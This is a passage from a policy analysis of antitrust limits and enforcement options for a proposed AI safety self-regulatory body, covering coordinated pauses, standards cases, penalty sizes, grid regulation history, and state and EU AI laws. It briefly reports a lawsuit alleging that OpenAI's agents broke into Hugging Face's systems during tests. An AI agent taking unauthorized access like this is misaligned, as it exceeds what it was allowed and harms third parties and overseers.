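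Fear of antitrust law already discourages some cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The article, written by people who had helped develop a bill to relax the law, concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says antitrust fears may also deter companies from other useful work, including joint safety testing and pooling resources.

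Coordinated delay is much riskier under antitrust law than sharing warnings. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. A court may treat a contract between the companies to pause as an illegal limit on output, but if each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to condemn. Each company could also contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

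His conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants a slowdown that outsiders can verify, because the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause credible also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

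Requiring every model to pass a certain test before release is legally safer than a pause, even though it delays the models that fail, because each company can still launch as soon as its own model passes. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), Herbert Hovenkamp, a prominent antitrust scholar, similarly prefers a properly constructed standards organization, which courts usually treat with deference, to a bare agreement to restrain innovation. He thinks such an agreement is unlikely to work because competitors left to decide how much to innovate will choose whatever is most profitable.

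### Private standards and private punishment

About 600 private organizations set standards in the United States, including standards for building materials and medical devices. Hovenkamp describes *Eliason* as the leading case. In it, a federal appeals court upheld the National Sanitation Foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators. To win, a manufacturer that failed to get approval had to show that the foundation had discriminated against it or that the arrangement was plainly unreasonable and anticompetitive. If SAFA published a sensible biology test and applied it equally, a developer whose model failed would probably lose a similar case.

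The process also has to be honest. In the *Allied Tube* case, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep a plastic competitor out of the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code. They recruited people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. Because many states adopted the code as law, the steel companies argued that they were lobbying, which antitrust law generally protects. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1988. Hoping that Congress will one day adopt their standards wouldn't excuse SAFA's founders if they rigged one against Meta's open-weight models.

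Punishing companies that break the rules carries more antitrust risk than writing the rules. The Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members designed and made women's dresses in the 1930s, had many of the features expected of an SRO. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, held hearings with a right of appeal, audited its members' books and fined members who supplied a banned shop. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order against the scheme, holding that the Guild could not act as an "extra-governmental agency" with its own trials and punishments, even if the copying was unlawful.

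In *Radiant Burners*, 20 years later, the American Gas Association had refused its safety seal to a gas burner, and utilities had refused to supply gas for it. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors had influenced the decision. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. If SAFA denied a start-up its certificate and the big cloud companies jointly refused to host the start-up's models, the start-up could bring a very similar complaint.

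Courts later became more tolerant of private groups that exclude a company. Since 1985 they have usually asked whether the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. That helps a small trade association more than it would help SAFA, because Google, one of SAFA's founders, sells computing power to other developers.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) shows why securities regulators have more freedom. The Exchange told its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a nonmember broker in Dallas, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Federal securities law required the Exchange to police its members and could therefore excuse some collective punishment, but not here, because the Exchange had denied Silver a chance to defend himself.

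In 1975 the Court went further and held that antitrust law did not apply to brokers' commissions that the Exchange had fixed under SEC supervision. Courts also generally protect FINRA from damages suits over its regulatory decisions, so an expelled broker appeals to the SEC instead. SAFA has no statute or supervisor to give it this protection. It could reduce its risk by publishing its criteria, explaining its decisions and holding hearings, but a developer that lost its certificate could still sue. Thomas proposes that the statute creating his SRO include an antitrust exception for safety coordination.

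### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, four paying AI chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, which the complaint calls SpaceXAI. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that *Buist v. Anthropic* makes a single claim under Section 1 and seeks triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

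The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement in public. Amodei proposed it in an essay, Musk replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis also endorsed it that day. They add that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July. Subscribers pay for ongoing improvements as well as the current model, so the plaintiffs say a slowdown would give subscribers less for the same money. They don't claim that prices rose, and they concede that the effect has not yet shown up in any product.

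*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The case will probably depend on whether there was an agreement. The Supreme Court has required more than parallel conduct since 2007, and praise for a competitor's essay is weak evidence of a commitment. The working group is better evidence of coordination, but planning a standards body is not the same as agreeing to slow down. If SAFA later certified that each of its founders had slowed its training, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case.

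At the beginning of October, no defendant had responded and no judge had certified a class. The defendants' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government didn't need to join the companies' safety talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. They may have had different work in mind, since a joint slowdown probably requires an antitrust waiver and hiring outside auditors does not.

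Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse".

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which gives the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. It doesn't name the experts or count their votes, but most opposed a formal exemption and thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and feared that if agencies started doing so, companies would ask them to weigh many other social goals. At least one was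 open to an exemption.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complains that the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, though the agencies are now considering new ones. But guidance only describes what the federal agencies intend to do, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. Guidance also proved insufficient in cybersecurity. The agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but Congress still passed an exemption 20 months later because companies remained uncertain.

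A bipartisan bill introduced in July, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would do something similar for AI by letting companies share information about serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. They could also agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost solely to address such dangers. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger.

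The bill would protect a verified slowdown better than current law does, but it would be less help to an SRO that wanted to punish a developer. Its protection for sharing information does not cover boycotts, which the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists among the conduct that would stay illegal. The Justice Department would also have to keep companies' notices of a planned delay confidential, so customers might not learn why a product was late.

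### Routes that already exist

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Current law includes several routes that a body like SAFA might try, and Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

| Route | Protection | Main limit |
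|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter or Federal Trade Commission opinion | The agency says whether it would object to a particular plan | Often takes months; does not bind private plaintiffs or states |
| Registration under a 2004 law on standards organizations | Courts apply the rule of reason and award single instead of triple damages | The body must be open and balanced and allow appeals; its participating companies are not covered |
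| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust suits for actions taken under the agreement | Needs a government sponsor and the attorney general's approval |
| Supervision by a state | Immunity from federal antitrust law | The state must adopt a clear policy and actively supervise the body |

The 2004 law looks the most convenient for a private body, but SAFA would have to give people from outside its three founders a real part in writing the standards. Even then, the founders themselves could face triple damages.

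The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let medical suppliers coordinate the production and distribution of protective equipment during the pandemic. The attorney general has to find that the companies couldn't reasonably achieve their purpose with less harm to competition, and officials oversee the meetings. Thomas's voluntary SRO would start under the act, but SAFA's founders could use it only by giving up their plan to work without government oversight.

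*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can act in place of the federal government and allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. But state officials would have to review the self-regulatory organization's decisions themselves. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied North Carolina's dental board immunity from federal antitrust law, even though it was a state agency, because practising dentists controlled it and the state had not supervised its campaign to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth.

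## What compels a developer to comply when no statute does

State supervision could make it lawful for developers to punish one another, but the punishment would still have to be large enough to change what a company does. The usual condition, which the economist Gary Becker gave in 1968, is that breaking a rule stops being worthwhile when the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. A self-regulatory organization can partly make up for a small penalty by finding more breaches, but even if it found every breach, the penalty would still have to exceed the gain.

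### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose Anthropic could release a model a month early by skipping a safety test it had promised to run. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, or about $5.7 billion a month. If we assume, for illustration, that the new model raised revenue by 10% and that Anthropic kept half of the increase after paying for the computing power to serve customers, the extra month would be worth about $283 million.

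| Penalty | Cost to Anthropic | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | $1 million | Impossible, since the gain is 283 times the fine |
| Fine of 3% of annual revenue, at the current rate | About $2 billion | More than 14% |
| 30-day suspension of all sales | About $2.8 billion | More than 10% |
| 30-day suspension of the new model only | About $283 million | Even certain punishment only cancels the gain |

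The million-dollar fine would not deter Anthropic under any plausible assumptions. If Anthropic kept only 15% of the extra revenue, in line with its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, it would still gain $85 million. A fixed fine works better on small companies. Under the same assumptions, a start-up with monthly revenue of $10 million would gain about $500,000, so a greater than 50% chance of being fined would be enough to deter it.

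The other results don't depend on the company's size. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its gain and penalties would all be smaller than Anthropic's in the same proportion, so the percentages in the table wouldn't change.

The size of a fine set at 3% of annual revenue depends heavily on which year's revenue counts. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Annualized, that would mean a fine of about $168 million, which is less than the gain, so Anthropic would profit even if punishment were certain. Fines based on the previous year's revenue work better for companies that grow slowly.

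The gain could also be much larger than $283 million. If the customers who arrived in that extra month stayed for a year, the gain would be about $3.4 billion, and a 3% fine would not deter the company. But a company that skips a test also risks an accident, a lawsuit and the loss of its safety staff, and these risks may already be enough to deter it.

Suspending all sales would probably hurt more than the table shows. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text and data the models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so most revenue would stop at once. The company would still owe money for much of the computing power it had reserved. Suspending only the new model would be easier but would be a weak penalty, because customers could go back to the old one.

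The percentages in the table are chances of punishment, which requires both detecting a breach and deciding to penalize it. If examiners found half of all breaches and the SRO punished a fifth of those, the chance of punishment would be 10%. Ten examiners stationed at each company all year might well find half. It is less certain that a board would then vote to fine Google or OpenAI $2 billion, particularly if the company could resign from the SRO instead of paying.

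### Why an SRO left alone is lenient

An SRO chooses how often to check for breaches and how harshly to punish them, and its members may prefer few checks and light penalties. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) explains why, using a mathematical model of brokers who might cheat their customers.

In one theory of self-regulation, a customer gives a broker money to invest, and only the broker sees how the investment turned out. A dishonest broker can report a bad result and keep the difference. To prevent this, customers can rely on the self-regulatory organization to investigate some of the bad reports and punish any lies, or promise the broker a success fee so large that he would rather report a good result truthfully.

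Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, put numbers on this. A good result pays 200 and a bad one pays 20, so a broker who lies about a good result keeps 180. If nobody investigates, the success fee has to be 180 as well, and the customer gets nothing from the broker's success. A broker who may lose everything if he lies will accept less. For a cautious broker of the kind they assume, the fee works out at

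fee = (1 − p)² × 180,

where p is the share of bad reports that someone investigates. The fee is about 83 if p is 32%, and about 20 if p is 67%.

Every investigation therefore lowers what brokers can charge. The SRO wants its members to prosper, so it prefers to investigate rarely, though not so rarely that very high fees drive too many customers away. In this example, an SRO left alone would choose an investigation rate of 32%, while a government acting for the customers would choose 67%. A single broker can't undo this by competing harder, because the fee needed to keep him honest depends on how often the SRO investigates. *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), an earlier version of the theory, showed that if brokers don't mind risk, controlling enforcement is worth as much to them as a monopoly.

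Now suppose the government can also investigate, at four times the cost, and sees the SRO's choice before making its own. If the SRO investigates 32% of bad reports, the government adds investigations. Customers pay for them, some customers leave, and the brokers' payoff falls from 17 to 10. If the SRO investigates 67%, the government has no reason to add any, and the brokers get 11. The SRO therefore chooses 67%, and the government doesn't investigate.

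The brokers gain only slightly from being strict (11 against 10), and the result is fairly sensitive to the numbers used. When Van Koten and Ortmann made good investment results more common but allowed only three levels of investigation, the SRO did better by staying lenient and leaving the rest to the government.

They also tried the game on 168 people in Prague, half playing the SRO and half the government. In the last few of ten rounds, 50–60% of pairs reached the outcome the theory predicts, compared with 11% expected from random choices. Those playing the government almost always responded sensibly, but those playing the SRO found it harder to anticipate the response. Participants could see the payoffs, so the experiment is decent evidence that people learn to respond to such a threat, but weak evidence of how real regulators behave.

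William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, expressed the same idea without mathematics. The Cato Institute quotes his hope that the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded but unused. For a developer deciding whether to obey SAFA, the important question is whether the government has any such enforcement power in reserve.

### Where the theory fits AI badly

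The government must be able to investigate developers on its own and be willing to do so more often than the SRO would. No federal agency can currently demand a frontier developer's test logs and fine it for skipping a test. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can take a model off the market, but it was reacting to a flaw that Amazon had found. An SRO has little reason to examine its members strictly if doing so doesn't change how likely the government is to intervene.

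The government also has to see how strict the SRO actually is. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (van Koten, 2018) drops this assumption and lets the SRO announce more investigations than it carries out. The model predicts that the SRO will then carry out none and leave them all to the government, and van Koten's experiments supported this. He thinks light supervision would fix the problem if someone checked that the SRO did what it announced and punished it if it didn't. SAFA has no such supervisor, so it could publish an impressive examination schedule and outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it was followed.

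A more basic difference is that a cheating broker hurts its own customers, who can demand better terms or invest elsewhere if they expect to be cheated. This limits how lenient the brokers' SRO can be. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from its developer. Their losses don't reduce the members' revenue, so an AI SRO might choose to investigate even less than the theory predicts for brokers.

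The theory also assumes that investigations always reveal the truth. An examiner of AI developers might spend weeks on a case and still be unable to say whether a test was good enough. If half her investigations end without an answer, the SRO has to do twice as many for the same deterrent effect, and its members will be even less willing to pay for them.

The theory also assumes that members share one interest, which makes sense for thousands of similar brokers. An AI SRO with five or twelve developers could be stricter than the theory predicts because competitors have an interest in seeing each other punished, though only on rules where the members' interests differ.

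An SRO can even weaken other pressures. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) found that the threat of SRO investigations can crowd out the penalties customers impose through a firm's reputation, leaving customers worse off. A business that now asks a developer detailed safety questions might stop asking once the developer has SAFA's certificate.

### What happened when electricity rules became compulsory

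The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the best real test because it had much the same job before and after Congress gave it enforcement power. Until 2007, its standards for the high-voltage grid were voluntary. Utilities helped write them and mostly said they followed them, but NERC could not fine a utility for violating them.

The industry knew this was a weakness. After two big blackouts in the western states in 1996, two panels, one advising the Energy Department and one appointed by NERC, recommended compulsory standards. By then, utilities were starting to compete, and a utility that spent money on reliability could no longer be sure of recovering it from its customers. Congress considered legislation several times but didn't pass it.

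The 2003 blackout began on 14 August, when a power line owned by the Ohio utility FirstEnergy sagged into an overgrown tree and shut down. Two more lines followed. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't understand what was happening, and the failure spread across eight states and Ontario. The official American and Canadian investigation listed seven violations of NERC's standards. FirstEnergy had not returned its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a major line, warned its neighbours, or trained its operators adequately. The regional coordinator responsible for overseeing the utility had been using outdated information.

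All of these were failures to follow existing rules, and a competent examiner could have found at least the poor training and the overgrown trees in advance. But a finding would have had little force, because FirstEnergy could have ignored a letter from NERC.

In August 2005, Congress finally passed a law that let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission certify one organization to write and enforce standards for every owner and operator of the high-voltage grid. The law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The commission chose NERC, and the first 83 standards became compulsory in June 2007, so a utility could no longer avoid them by resigning from NERC.

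NERC and the commission have since used their powers against large companies. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout. In 2019 NERC fined a utility $10 million for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards, and the press identified the company as Duke Energy. Utilities report most violations themselves, partly because they can expect a smaller penalty for doing so. Few reported violations when the rules were voluntary, so a rise in recorded violations after 2007 doesn't mean that utilities became more careless.

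It is harder to say how much more reliable the grid became. Trees now rarely grow into major transmission lines. This is probably the clearest improvement, because NERC made the trimming rule compulsory and violations are easy to see. North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but such blackouts were always rare and utilities have installed better monitoring equipment, so their absence isn't strong evidence that the fines worked.

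In 2011, cold weather knocked out many power stations in Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) advised owners to protect their equipment from freezing, but NERC made the advice a guideline rather than a compulsory standard. Equipment froze again in February 2021. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. The first compulsory cold-weather standards took effect two years later. The 2021 storm was worse, so a binding rule might not have prevented every failure. Still, many owners ignored the guideline even though NERC had a statute, a supervisor and the power to fine throughout those ten years.

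The electricity example therefore supports the case for a statute, but applying it to AI raises two problems. First, nobody can measure the thoroughness of a biology test as well as a grid examiner can measure the distance between a tree and a power line. Second, the fines would be too small. At $1 million a day, a developer that released a model 30 days early would owe $30 million, about a tenth of the illustrative gain.

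### Deposits and contracts

Without a statute, SAFA's members could still bind themselves by contract. Each could agree to pay a fixed sum if an independent arbitrator found that it had skipped a required test. On the figures used for Anthropic, the payment would have to exceed $566 million to deter a breach that had a 50% chance of being punished. Anthropic could afford that, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

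But American courts might not enforce such a payment. They generally uphold an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, and refuse to enforce one that is meant to punish. If OpenAI skipped a test and no harm followed, SAFA would struggle to show that it had lost half a billion dollars. Competitors could more plausibly claim that they had lost sales to the early release, but asking a court to protect them from a faster rival would invite the antitrust objections to private punishment.

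A deposit might work better. Each member could put money in an account that SAFA's arbitrator controls and get it back, with interest, after a year without a breach. SAFA would already hold the money when it ruled, and the company would have to sue to recover it. A court could still decide that the forfeiture was a penalty, but the delay and publicity would discourage some companies from suing.

The members would have to agree to all this before any of them knew who would break a rule first, which is the best time to ask. None of the published plans for SAFA includes a deposit or an agreed payment. If the founders leave both out of its charter, it will be reasonable to doubt that they want a body that can punish them.

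### Insurance and lawsuits

An insurer could charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer can. That pressure works on utilities because they need the cover, but a developer with more than $100 billion available can pay for most accidents itself, and no insurer offers enough cover for a catastrophe.

Insurers also have little experience pricing AI risk, and in 2025 some began seeking permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports, and says it is unclear which laws would apply. If Anthropic can't predict its own liability, an insurer will probably charge every developer a high price or limit coverage, and neither would reward a developer for running its tests.

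Lawsuits may come to matter more. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. They argue that the break-in violated California's law against unauthorized computer access, and that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own. If they win, other developers will have a financial reason to monitor agents during tests. But the suit came after the damage, and a plaintiff usually can't sue over a skipped test that hurt nobody.

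SAFA could make such lawsuits more effective even if it had no power to fine developers. Courts often look at an industry's own standards when they decide whether a company was negligent. A developer that had signed SAFA's testing standard and then ignored it would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful. The risk of losing in court also gives developers a reason to keep the standard vague.

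### Government purchasing

Thomas proposes that the government buy AI only from developers that follow approved standards. Federal contracts bring prestige and access to interesting work, but they are small compared with the rest of the market. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, an amount Anthropic now earns in little more than a day.

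The government has already tried to use its purchasing power to pressure Anthropic, though for a different purpose. In February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic went to court instead of giving in. Its revenue grew by about 144% in the following quarter, so losing federal customers evidently didn't ruin it. A company might give in more easily over a safety test than over a principle it had defended in public, but the episode doesn't suggest that purchasing rules could hold a developer to a promise it badly wanted to break.

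### Cloud providers

Cloud providers have more leverage, because most developers can't train or sell a model without them. A provider could require customers by contract to pass SAFA's tests, and cut off any that don't. A provider would be safer acting alone, since an agreement among providers could count as a boycott.

But the providers also want developers' business. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure, and a provider that suspended it would be turning away one of its largest customers. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI. Because they benefit from a developer's growth, they are poor judges of whether it should stop selling for a month. Anthropic is also building its own dedicated infrastructure, which will weaken the providers' leverage over it, and Google has never needed another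 company's computers.

### Investors and customers

Shareholders can punish a company by selling its shares or voting out its directors, but Anthropic's outside shareholders won't have enough votes to remove the board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company they own. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board and can remove the directors it has chosen.

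The trust is an unusual and possibly valuable safeguard. Its trustees could dismiss directors who ignored a bad report from an examiner, without waiting for a regulator or worrying about the share price. But outsiders can't make the trustees act. Google and Meta have nothing similar, and their founders control large blocks of votes.

Securities law may do more than shareholders' votes, because it can punish a false report of compliance even though it was passed for a different reason. It is illegal for a public company to mislead investors about something important to them. If Anthropic told investors that it had run every test in its safety framework and knew that it hadn't, the SEC and investors could both sue. This helps only if the company makes a specific claim, and lawyers will advise it to say that it "aims" to follow its framework.

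The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives its customers, including by breaking a public promise. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with dangerous AI after the September accord, he named the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, William Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, predicts that customers would compel compliance because no consumer or business would use AI developed outside an SRO's standards, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. But federal law requires nearly all brokers to belong to FINRA, so investors seldom have the option of using one that doesn't. AI customers do have alternatives, and many have chosen Chinese open-weight models that are cheaper and haven't passed any American test. A bank may well insist on a certificate that a model won't leak its data, but it has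 much less reason to pay more for a model that has passed a test for biological risks.

### California, New York and the European Union

Public law already makes some safety promises enforceable. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026.

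| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model, report serious incidents |
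| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforced by | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Power to examine models | None of its own | None comparable to the EU's | The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself |

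SB 53 could give an industry body's rules some of the force of a statute without action by Congress, because a large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. If OpenAI promised in its framework to let SAFA's examiners see its test logs, refusing them would violate California law, and the attorney general could sue. A developer could also make SAFA's testing standard a legal duty for itself by adopting it in its framework.

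A developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how well it follows its framework. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. This may help detect problems more than any audit would, since OpenAI staff had warned about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident.

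The state laws' million-dollar fine was too small to deter anyone in the illustrative calculation. A court might count several violations in one release, but it would need to find hundreds to match the gain, and New York's higher fine for repeat offences doesn't change this. The state laws therefore work mainly by making a breach official. A lawsuit from the attorney general would embarrass a developer and give private plaintiffs useful evidence, which might cost a company about to sell shares to the public much more than the fine.

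An early dispute over SB 53 showed how hard it can be to establish a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against acting on their own in harmful ways. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. An SRO with a clear standard could have prevented the dispute, or at least settled it before the release.

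European law is much stronger. The Commission can require a developer to hand over information, examine a model through its programming interface or source code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. These powers give the Commission most of what an examiner needs, and the fines it can impose might deter breaches. But a 3% fine is based on revenue from the previous financial year, so a company whose revenue has since grown tenfold may still find a breach profitable.

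Most leading developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains in detail how to comply with the law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the law and has to show in some other way that it complies. SAFA could build its standard on the code, and a developer that broke the standard would then risk an EU investigation as well as a complaint from its competitors.

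The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short to judge whether it will use them on an American company. The US government has objected strongly to European fines on American technology firms, and the Commission may hesitate. Its authority also depends on the European market, so it would have much less power over a risky model that a developer released first in the United States or used only inside the company.

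Even so, these laws put SAFA in a better position than NERC was in before 2005. The companies have legal duties to test models or follow published frameworks, and a public authority can already punish a breach. A developer that ignored an examiner would take a real legal risk in Europe and a small one in California.

### The bill that failed in the Senate

Congress could replace this patchwork with a single law but has shown little sign of agreeing on one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three competing proposals in mid-September. John Kennedy wanted a way to shut AI systems down, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. None was scheduled for a vote.

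A bipartisan group of senators was drafting a bill that would have come closer to a real backstop. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

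On the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would mandate safety reviews. He sought unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner promised to keep trying.

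The objection is poor evidence of how many senators oppose mandatory reviews, because nobody else had to vote. It does show that supporters will need time for a full debate, and probably 60 votes to end it, before the Senate can vote on the reviews.

If Congress returns to the bipartisan draft, the clause overriding state laws will matter a great deal to an industry body. Giving up a $1 million fine for a federal power to block models would be a good trade. But if negotiators kept the override and weakened the blocking power to win more votes, a developer could have fewer legal reasons to follow its own safety framework than it has now.

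## Whether Congress could lawfully delegate the power, and who would supervise

If Congress created a self-regulatory organization for AI, a company could sue, arguing that Congress can't give government power to a private body. It could cite several recent rulings. The outcome would depend mainly on how much control the law gave the organization's government supervisor.

### What the private nondelegation doctrine requires

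The private nondelegation doctrine allows a private body to exercise regulatory power only under real government control. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that also bound smaller producers. The Court objected to letting companies regulate their own competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised law, under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

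A law that simply made SAFA's standards binding on Meta and xAI would look a lot like the arrangement the Court rejected, while a supervised SRO looks more like the one it accepted.

The Court set a fairly low bar for government approval in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and a private nonprofit estimates how much the fund needs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget, can revise its estimates and sets the final charge. Challengers complained that the FCC approved whatever the nonprofit sent it. The Court found it sufficient that nothing took effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given."

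So the supervisor of an AI body could lawfully approve a new biology test in an afternoon, but it would have to do so before the test took effect. In April, Thomas wanted new benchmarks to take effect at once, with a period in which the agency could suspend them. By July, he had concluded that the supervisor must approve every new rule. His April proposal might still be lawful for small changes, such as replacing leaked test questions under a procedure the supervisor had already approved, but it would be much riskier for a new test that could keep a model off the market.

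### The horseracing cases

The litigation over horse racing is a better guide than *Consumers' Research* to what an AI body could do to its members, because *Consumers' Research* did not concern investigations or punishment. In 2020 Congress authorized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional because the FTC did not control the rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to repeal, add to or modify the rules, as a later Fifth Circuit opinion recounts. An AI statute would probably need to give the supervising agency a similar power.

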